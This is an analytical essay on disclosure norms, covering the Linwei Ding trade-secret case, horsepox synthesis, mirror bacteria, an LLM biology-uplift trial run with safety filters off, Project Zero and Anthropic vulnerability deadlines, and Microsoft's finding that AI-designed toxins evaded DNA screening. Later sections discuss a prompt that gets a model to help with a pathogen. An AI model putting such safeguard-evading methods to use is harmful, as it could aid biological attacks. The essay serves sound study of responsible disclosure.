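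In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious charge because it requires that the thief intend to benefit a foreign government or know that the theft would do so. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence merely suggested that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria let the theft convictions stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports.

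On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which included five Chinese entities according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

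A test of discretion would probably have told Google very little about Ding. Such a test measures whether someone can recognise sensitive information and knows who should have it. A thief can pass, because recognising sensitive material is how he knows what is worth taking. Thieves also have to keep secrets, and Ding kept his Chinese ventures from Google for more than a year. A test at hiring would not have found a plan to steal if, as prosecutors said, he began stealing only three years later, when a startup was courting him. Detecting dishonesty or divided loyalties requires a different kind of screening, which has its own problems.

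Ding gave himself away because he was looking for investors and had to tell them what he could build, not because he talked carelessly. A test that happened to catch boastful people might have flagged him, but it would still have missed a quieter thief.

Google could have protected the documents better by limiting access. Suppose that each of 160,000 people has a one-in-100,000 chance of stealing a document they can open. The chance that at least one steals it is about 80%. If only 1,600 people can open it, the chance falls to about 1.6%, and nobody has to guess who the thief will be. The jury's verdict means that Google's protections were good enough for the documents to count legally as trade secrets, which is a much lower standard than making them hard to steal.

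## The horsepox synthesis and caution about publishing in biosecurity

Linwei Ding copied documents that Google wanted to keep private. In biology, the hard cases usually involve scientists who have good reasons to publish their work. Publication lets others check the work and act on it, and it builds careers. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish. Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also help someone do harm.

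### Mousepox and bird flu

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so a similar change might help smallpox get past its vaccine. Lewis and colleagues recount that the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another team might otherwise make such a change to a contagious virus without seeing the danger. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough, which prompted work on smallpox drugs. Another team at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that the researchers should never have attempted the experiment.

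The next big dispute was over H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and 2018. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended against publishing the two papers. It changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out that year.

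Opponents feared that publishing the sequences of the modified viruses would make a malicious project much easier. Supporters replied that people who monitor bird flu need to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the adversaries in this case, because secrecy makes a natural outbreak harder to spot, even though openness helps anyone planning a deliberate one. By the time the board considered the question, Fouchier had already told a conference that the modification was possible, so the board could at most withhold the details.

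### How the horsepox work came out

Horsepox does not make people ill and probably no longer exists in the wild. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta recreated the virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. The work caused alarm because the same general approach could be used on variola, the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people before its eradication in 1980, and only Russia and the United States officially hold stocks of the virus.

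Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, gives the sequence of events. Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in November 2016. Tonix, the New York drug company that had paid for it, issued a press release in March 2017, and the journal *Science* brought the story to a wide audience that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper. MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* adds that several people wrote to journals urging them not to publish it. *PLOS One* sent the paper to its publisher's committee on dual-use research, which found that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journal published it on 19 January 2018.

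No American rule prevented this. The policies on dual-use research covered only federally funded work on a list of dangerous agents, which didn't include horsepox. *Risky Business*, a response from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the publisher's wish for a debate but said such debates should happen before the research. By the time *PLOS One* decided, the news that someone had made a pox virus from ordered DNA had been in the press for six months, so the journal could still have withheld the method but not the fact that it worked.

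### The authors' defence and the case against it

Noyce and Evans (2018) defend the work in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They argue that a talented expert did not need their paper, because other scientists had rebuilt the polio virus in 2002 and much of the knowledge needed for pox viruses was already in print. They add that a reader without advanced training and inside knowledge would still fail, because published methods leave out details that experts take for granted. Evans had made the first point more bluntly in a 2017 interview in Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, saying that "nobody in the field is surprised about that".

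They also hoped for a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox was a reasonable candidate because historical and genetic evidence suggests that early smallpox vaccines may have come from horses. They expected the same tools to help design viruses that attack cancer. They had informed the WHO of their interests, obtained their university's approvals and a legal review, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

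If everyone saw the result coming, publishing it carries less risk, but it also has less benefit because the field learns little from a result it expected. The case for publishing then depends mostly on the vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, examined that part of the case in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018) and found "a weak scientific foundation and an even weaker business case". He doubted that the project would lead to a licensed product.

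It is also unclear whether the team had to synthesise the virus. Evans said there was no other way to get it, but NPR's *Did pox virus research put potential profits ahead of public safety?* (2018) reported another possibility. According to Lentzos, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held samples but would not let the team use them commercially. Noyce and Evans write that synthesis offered "commercial freedom to operate". Wanting to sell a vaccine is a respectable motive, but at least part of the benefit of synthesis was avoiding a licensing problem.

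Experts, including some who take information hazards seriously, disagreed about how much the paper helped anyone make smallpox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) held that the research "crosses a red line" because its techniques apply directly to variola. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such work would remain technically hard even after publication, which limits who could misuse it. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning. His opinion deserves some discount because he was defending a decision he had a part in. Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, mentions that Thiel had been the paper's academic editor. Gronvall had no such role, and she also co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*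 with Lewis.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, observes that the published horsepox methods led to press coverage spelling out their implications, which carried the hazard to far more people than would ever read a virology paper. This is an attention hazard, and the critics' own arguments added to it. By contrast, when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, nobody seemed to notice, as Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*. The method got less attention as a result, but hardly anyone was asking whether the company should be doing this work.

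### A case of the unilateralist's curse?

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis was an instance of the unilateralist's curse. In a passage that Lentzos quotes, Lewis imagines 100 scientists who each decide, in good faith, whether making horsepox would benefit humanity. If even one of them wrongly decides that it would, the virus gets made.

The experiment only partly fits this description, because few laboratories could have done it and Evans consulted more people than a typical unilateralist would. But asking whether a project is legal and safely run is different from asking a group of informed people whether anyone should do it. The virus also already existed by the time the federal agencies evaluated the paper.

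A journal that rejects a paper cannot stop another from accepting it. If each journal has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful paper, an author willing to try three has about a 49% chance of getting it published. If the first two journals refused the horsepox paper because of the danger, the researchers should have counted those refusals as evidence against their own judgment, as Bostrom's principle of conformity would require. But journals also reject papers for reasons unrelated to risk, such as lack of novelty.

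Lentzos wanted groups to make these decisions, and wanted scientists, funders and publishers to have to prove the absence of danger before going ahead. Group decisions address the unilateralist's curse directly. But researchers can almost never prove the absence of danger, and funders who strictly required it would stop a great deal of useful work on disease. Noyce and Evans preferred to control the products. For example, possessing variola is a crime in Canada, and DNA synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences. This approach depends heavily on those checks, because laws against possession do little to deter someone who already intends mass murder.

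### Why biosecurity leans towards withholding

Lewis and colleagues want researchers to disclose information in whatever way helps well-meaning people most relative to malicious ones. They do not argue for secrecy in general, and they cite the botulinum toxin case, where withholding a sequence slowed the correction of an error, as an example of caution going wrong. Still, most of their working rules favour holding back when in doubt.

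Uncertainty about a hazard should normally make researchers more careful, because underestimating a danger could lead to a pandemic, while overestimating it loses some scientific progress. They should also judge a finding by the technology of the coming years, not just today's. Noyce and Evans give a reason for this in their own defence, which shows that the cost of gene synthesis had fallen about 250-fold in ten years.

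Attackers and defenders also need different amounts of detail. After the mousepox paper, a health ministry could decide to start paying for drugs knowing only that a vaccine might fail, while someone trying to copy the result would need the method. So a warning can often reach defenders with the most dangerous part left out. The H5N1 papers are the exception, because surveillance laboratories need to know which mutations to look for.

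Biological weaknesses also usually take longer to fix than software flaws. A software company can often release a fix within weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes years to develop and test, and then has to reach millions of people. Even if attackers and defenders learn of a biological weakness on the same day, the defenders may be exposed for most of a decade.

Such a rule of caution works only if someone applies it early. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, since a public quarrel over suppressing a paper draws attention to it and may even reward researchers who want notoriety. A discreet scientist would ask what an experiment might reveal before doing it, while they can still drop or change the plan easily and without disclosing anything.

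### Why the mirror life group published

In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about mirror bacteria, a danger that few people outside their field had heard of. Many of the molecules of life come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism with every such molecule reversed. Stanford's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) lists untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems as possible results. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the warning in *Science*, alongside a 300-page technical report. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises the report's claim that such organisms could spread quickly across the world and fatally infect people.

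At first sight, the group seems to have done what Lewis and colleagues warn against, publicising a new way to cause a catastrophe at length and with famous signatories. These even included Kevin Esvelt and Tom Inglesby, who had both called during the horsepox debate for changes to how journals review and publish dual-use research.

Their explanation rests mainly on timing. The J. Craig Venter Institute's release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) says that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away but that scientists had begun early work towards them. Mark Davis, a Stanford immunologist in the group, said that "by thinking about it now, we can prevent that future completely". The people most likely to create a mirror bacterium first were therefore ordinary researchers who meant no harm, working in many laboratories and countries.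 Nobody could have warned them all privately, or persuaded funders to stop supporting the work without saying why.

Unlike the horsepox team, which published a working method that other people then warned about, the mirror life group published its warning before a method existed. In terms of Lewis's puzzle, the group revealed one piece while the hardest ones were still unknown, to persuade the people who might find the others to stop looking. A shorter paper would have revealed less, but scientists are unlikely to abandon promising research because of a danger they can't check.

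The decision to publish could still turn out badly. A state that wants a terrible weapon now knows of a candidate, and that can't be undone. The group was betting that well-meaning scientists would otherwise have been the first to develop it, and that enough of them would listen. Publishing also benefited the biosecurity field, because outsiders struggle to judge how serious a threat is when experts withhold details. One reader, commenting under *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, welcomed finally having a concrete example to discuss, instead of "everything shrouded in secrecy".

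### Is information what attackers lack?

Withholding a method protects people only if the method is what an attacker lacks. Many scholars of biological weapons think that skill matters more than written methods. Growing cells and viruses takes practice and the ability to recognise what has gone wrong, and scientists seldom write this "tacit knowledge" down. If these scholars are right, publishing is less dangerous than it seems. The importance of skill also matters for AI companies, because their models may help people with skill as well as facts.

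Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Using a harmless virus, they attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

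The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

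The internet group is more relevant to the argument about publishing because its members could read nearly anything in the open literature. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, yet over 93% of them failed, so information alone was not enough for most beginners with eight weeks. But five did succeed, and a trained biologist, who could make use of the horsepox paper, would start far ahead of them. A real attacker, however, would also have to find the materials and equipment and join the steps into one working process, which the participants did not have to do.

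### What the null result leaves open

The trial cannot settle the matter even for the models it tested, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. They say nobody should use the result as an estimate of the worst case.

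*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) changes the explanation for the failures. It reports a later study of the participants' records by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, covering one task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made poor lab technique look like the obstacle. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and according to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the lab work itself could therefore be as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

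The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so 41% is probably too high for the rest. But many people failed at a step that needs no manual skill, and the models had often given them bad advice about it, so they did lack good information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they suggest that a new trial could find a larger effect.

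Other evidence supports this but is not conclusive. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with a study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. AI developers are also running tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that the model gave no material help, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

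This uncertainty affects old papers as well as new ones. When Noyce and Evans wrote that only highly trained people could use their method, they were describing the readers of 2018. The paper is still public, and if AI models eventually supply the skill that other readers lack, it will become more dangerous even if no one discloses anything more. A researcher deciding what to publish has to consider future readers, who will have better help than anyone has today.

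## Disclosure deadlines in computer security, compared with biosecurity

A virologist who withholds a method may keep it from others for years, but someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can't count on that, because criminals and spies are searching the same code. Partly for this reason, computer security researchers tell the software's maker about a flaw in private, then publish the details after a set period, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. This practice would alarm most people in biosecurity.

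### How the deadline came about

In the 1990s, software companies often ignored private reports of flaws, and some threatened the researchers who sent them. Frustrated researchers began posting full details to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which pushed companies to act but gave attackers the same information at the same time. Coordinated disclosure emerged as the compromise, in which a researcher first tells whoever can fix the flaw and tells the public later.

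That left open who decides how much later. Project Zero (2019), a team at Google that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, recounts that for over a decade Google's researchers let the software's maker decide. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. A company that thinks nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry, so Project Zero began giving every company the same 90-day deadline.

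From July 2025 until November 2026, the rule worked like this:

1. The team sends the company a detailed technical description of the flaw, and the 90 days begin.
2. Within about a week, the team announces publicly that it has reported a flaw, naming the company, the product and the deadline.
3. If the company releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details.
4. If the company needs slightly longer and commits to a fix within 14 days of the deadline, the team can wait for it, but publishes by day 120 at the latest.
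5. Otherwise, the team publishes on day 90. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only 7 days.

The 30 extra days date from 2021 and give users time to install the fix, which can take weeks in a complex corporate network (The Record, 2021). Google and Microsoft quarrelled over the rigid deadline in 2015, according to Tech Brew, and Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension that February. In one earlier case, a company's monthly update was due two days after the deadline.

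The early announcement was new in 2025. Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero explained that a chip maker might fix a flaw in its driver months before phone makers put the fix into their phones, and that the phone makers might not know there was a fix to ask for. In a typical notice, the team announced that it had reported a flaw in Dolby's Unified Decoder on 27 June and that the deadline was 25 September. Willis denied that such notices would help attackers, arguing that everyone already knows complex software has flaws. That was a fair answer at the time, but naming a product does narrow the search, and searching has since become much easier.

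By July 2025, companies had fixed 95.5% of the flaws Project Zero had reported to them within the deadline, including extensions. One company responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled how often it released security updates. These figures probably overstate the benefit to users as a whole, because Project Zero concedes that some companies prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline.

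The rule also requires strict secrecy until the deadline. Within Google, normally only the team and a few engineers working with it see a report. Project Zero usually refuses to tell other affected organisations early, because it found that early sharing led to leaks and slower fixes. Someone who follows the rule has to keep a valuable secret for three months and then disclose it on a date they can't easily change.

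### Kaufman's comparison of the two cultures

In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, described three habits that are good in computer security but would be bad in biosecurity.

Security researchers publish how they found a flaw as well as what it is, so that others can learn to find similar ones. This helps defenders because programmers learn which mistakes to avoid and can sometimes eliminate a whole class of flaws. In biology, teaching people to find new ways to make viruses more dangerous could do more harm than publishing any single example, because each person who learned the method might find another.

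Good security researchers also try to break into new systems so that the flaws can be fixed. If they get in by hand, they write a demonstration that does it in milliseconds, which makes the flaw hard for the company to dismiss. They may also publish tools that search for flaws automatically. The biological equivalent of a demonstration would be making a dangerous organism to prove that someone could. Biologists can't avoid this kind of work altogether, because scientists have to isolate and grow a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine, as Kendall Hoyt pointed out in Slate. But a pathogen could escape from the laboratory and infect people, which a demonstration of a software flaw can't do.

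The third habit is curiosity. By the standards of computer security, a researcher who is told "you don't need to know that" should find out anyway. In biosecurity, the same remark is an ordinary use of the need-to-know rule, and a person who keeps digging gives colleagues a reason to tell them less.

Kaufman explains the caution by imagining a world where computer security never developed as a field. In it, self-driving cars and surgical robots run on old, insecure software whose developers have moved on. Anyone who made a serious effort could cause immense destruction, but the people with the skill have better things to do. If a crowd of enthusiasts arrived and began publishing every vulnerability they found, the results would be terrible. Kaufman thinks biology is in roughly this position.

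The analogy helps explain the caution, but it also shows a drawback of secrecy. In Kaufman's imagined world, nobody is fixing the software, so if everyone stays quiet, it remains dangerous until someone with bad intentions makes the effort to exploit it. Kaufman partly acknowledges this drawback, saying he would like people in biosecurity to be able to talk openly about what worries them most, because they could then move faster and set priorities more easily. He also says the norms he describes are common among effective altruists and people with similar views. Many other biologists follow older norms, from a time when the main threat was natural disease, and are more open than security researchers. A newcomer to biology may therefore have colleagues who disagree about what counts as discreet.

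### When publication helps defenders more

Kaufman attributes most of the difference to what happens after people learn of a weakness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more general account, which compares how much a publication helps attackers and defenders beyond what each group would have learned anyway.

The case for disclosure depends first on whether a fix exists. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by changing a few lines of code. But there is still no vaccine for HIV, so detailed knowledge of how to make a similar virus would help an attacker far more than a health ministry. The imbalance is even clearer for nuclear weapons, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against an attack.

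A fix also has to reach people, which takes longer for hardware than for software that can update itself over the internet. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Project Zero itself has made allowances for hardware, waiting 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

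The two fields also differ in who is harmed. A software flaw mainly endangers the people and organisations that use the program, and they can often switch it off or limit its access until a fix arrives. A contagious disease spreads to people who had no part in the decision and have no easy way to protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the greater the possible harm, the more it matters if someone discloses too much or too little.

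The last consideration is the number of able and willing attackers. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. In computing, many people attack systems for a living, and the best find the same flaws as the defenders, so secrecy protects users only briefly. In biology, few people have both the skill and the wish to cause an epidemic. A finding may stay secret for years, and publishing it could give one of those few people the knowledge they lacked.

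Researchers often defend a publication by arguing that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice conflicts with Aird's second question, about how much difference one more disclosure would make. Aird's question is better for predicting the effect of a single disclosure. But if ten teams each publish because they expect the other nine to, the finding becomes public even though every team would have preferred to keep it private.

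### Where AI findings fall

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. Both sides of the debate over that decision drew on practices in computer security. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". One of two students who rebuilt the model objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

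Shevlane and Dafoe thought these comparisons were misleading, because many misuses of AI exploit the ways people ordinarily interact and cannot be patched. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can correct with an update. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

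AI findings now vary too much for the average to be very useful. A trick that gets past the safeguards of a model running on its developer's own computers is like a software flaw, because the developer can block it for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers tell each other about such risks and their remedies, and uses coordinated disclosure as its example. Coordinated disclosure works less well if the same trick defeats several companies' models, and hardly at all if anyone can download the model, since the developer can't recall the copies. A capability insight, such as the looping method in Astra, has no fix, so waiting 90 days to publish it would delay the harm but wouldn't give anyone time to prepare a defence.

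A single finding can also contain both kinds of information. If a prompt gets a model to give useful help with a pathogen, the developer may be able to block the prompt within days, but the model's answer will be just as dangerous after 90 days. Researchers should therefore treat the prompt as they would a software vulnerability and the answer as they would other hazardous biological information.

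### AI and the 90-day clock

The 90-day deadline rests on the assumptions that a flaw will probably stay secret for that long and that the software's maker can fix it in that time. AI has weakened both assumptions, although software maintainers can use AI too.

The chance that attackers find a flaw grows with each day it goes unfixed, just as the chance that a secret leaks grows with each person who knows it. If attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw on any given day, they have about a 9% chance of finding it within 90 days. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance over 90 days rises to about 60%, and fixing the flaw on day 30 instead of day 90 would lower it to about 26%. But a shorter deadline helps only if the fix arrives sooner. Publishing the flaw on day 30 without a fix reveals it to every attacker who hasn't already found it.

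In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains Project Zero's current view that AI models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. The models also make it easier to identify a flaw from its fix by comparing the old code with the new. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can now use a flaw as soon as the fix appears.

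If so, Project Zero's old defence of publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker. The team used to argue that publication made little difference to attackers in the short term, because a typical report covered only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. When AI models can build much of the rest, less skilled people can use a published report.

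### A backlog of AI-found flaws

Project Zero's researchers now find several software flaws a week, up from a few a year. Anthropic has been finding them on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that people could no longer check, report and fix flaws as quickly as AI found them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

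By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. According to Anthropic's progress dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

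On that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 fixes, or about 12%, because it includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. Many reports may also have been too recent to judge maintainers fairly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the September count of reported but unfixed flaws at 2,096, so more than half of the 4,866 were added in the following two months. Even so, maintainers clearly have far more reports than they have dealt with.

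Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so one of Garrity's criticisms in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) seems to be mistaken. It treats a jump in duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for Garrity's worry.

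Reports also take work to read. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed 6 as low in severity. The number of reports from all sources led curl to change its rules in October. According to Cornelißen, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must now report it in public, because handling private reports takes too much work.

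Anthropic gives outsiders a way to check what it is withholding. Before it tells a maintainer about a flaw, it can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the full description. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm it matches. This is a stronger version of the registration idea in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, because Anthropic can't later change its account of what it knew without anyone noticing.

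### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 both companies responded by tightening their rules. Project Zero dropped the 14-day extension and the 30 days for users on 13 November, and now publishes a fixed number of days after its report, regardless of when a fix appears. That number is 90 for now and will fall to 60 and then 30. The effect is easiest to see for a flaw that a company fixes on day 47:

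| Rule | In force | Details published | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 + 30 | 2021 to November 2026 | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Full 90 | From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Full 60 | From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Full 30 | From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | 17 days before |

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would cut its own 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic can allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

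The companies disagree about what to do once a fix is out. Anthropic will normally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can update. Silvanovich argues that this kind of delay creates a "false sense of secrecy", since attackers can learn the details from the fix. If Silvanovich is right, Anthropic's delay mostly keeps defenders uninformed. The delay still makes sense if some attackers would use a published explanation but wouldn't bother to study a fix.

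They also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Silvanovich gives every flaw the same deadline because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic wants maintainers to deal with the worst flaws first, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally accept the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. A maintainer could therefore gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate.

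Neither policy solves the problem that developers may lack the time to fix every flaw by the deadline. Deadlines were meant for companies that could fix a flaw but preferred not to. A volunteer who receives seven reports and spends two weeks on each in turn will need 14 weeks to finish. The companies that Project Zero consulted warned that some of them might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible, and feared that staff would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more dangerous flaws. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in stages. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, and to include a suggested fix where it can.

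Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own deadline. When it announced that it was cutting the deadline for serious bugs from 90 days to 30, it was still holding reports of serious flaws that had passed the 90-day limit (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). It gave the maintainers 30 more days. Withholding the reports may have protected users, but maintainers who see one deadline pass without consequences have less reason to expect the next one to be enforced.

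Slow fixes are a reason to keep dangerous biological findings secret, but in software they have led Google and Anthropic to disclose vulnerabilities sooner, because the companies no longer expect the flaws to stay secret. If AI models make dangerous biological findings equally easy to rediscover, secrecy will protect people less in biology too, but a short disclosure deadline still won't help when nobody can produce a fix.

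### Moving from one field to the other

Blaze had come to locks from computer security, where publishing a flaw like the one in master-key systems was normal. Locksmiths called publishing it irresponsible. Each side followed the habits of its own trade, but the locksmiths had the better argument about how hard the flaw would be to fix.

AI safety work can require both sets of habits in one job. Suppose a tester who used to look for software flaws finds a prompt like the one described above, which gets a model to help with a pathogen. Out of habit, the tester refines the prompt until it works every time, saves the most detailed answers as proof, teaches the method to colleagues and plans to publish everything after 90 days. This would be thorough, considerate work in computer security, but here the refined prompt and saved answers are a new hazard, and each colleague who learns the method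 might leak it. The tester should have stopped as soon as there was enough evidence for the developer to act on, and asked who was allowed to see it.

A biosecurity specialist can make the opposite mistake and keep a software flaw too secret. Suppose one joins a software team, notices that a hospital's appointment system lets strangers read patients' records, and mentions it only to a trusted colleague. Neither tells the company that makes the system, because they don't want to spread the information further. The flaw therefore stays unfixed, and the patients' records are unprotected when a criminal finds it.

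An employer should therefore judge a candidate's record by the norms of the field where they earned it. A security researcher who has published dozens of attacks on schedule is not indiscreet, having also kept dozens of secrets for months. The employer would learn more by asking what the researcher would do with a flaw that nobody can fix. A candidate who would still publish it after 90 days does not understand why the deadline exists.

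## Microsoft's restricted release of findings on DNA synthesis screening

In 2023 a team led by Microsoft found a flaw in DNA synthesis screening software, which helps to prevent biological attacks. The team demonstrated the flaw by designing thousands of possible toxins on a computer. The discovery called for the habits of both computer security and biosecurity, because companies could start fixing the software within weeks, but no fix would make any toxins among the designs less dangerous. The team published the flaw after the companies had fixed their software, and still restricts who can see the designs.

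Scientists who want to test a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a specialised company. According to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools*, these companies generally check both the customer and the requested sequence, following voluntary guidance. Microsoft's team found that AI protein-design tools could alter known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them.

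### Who learned of the flaw, and when

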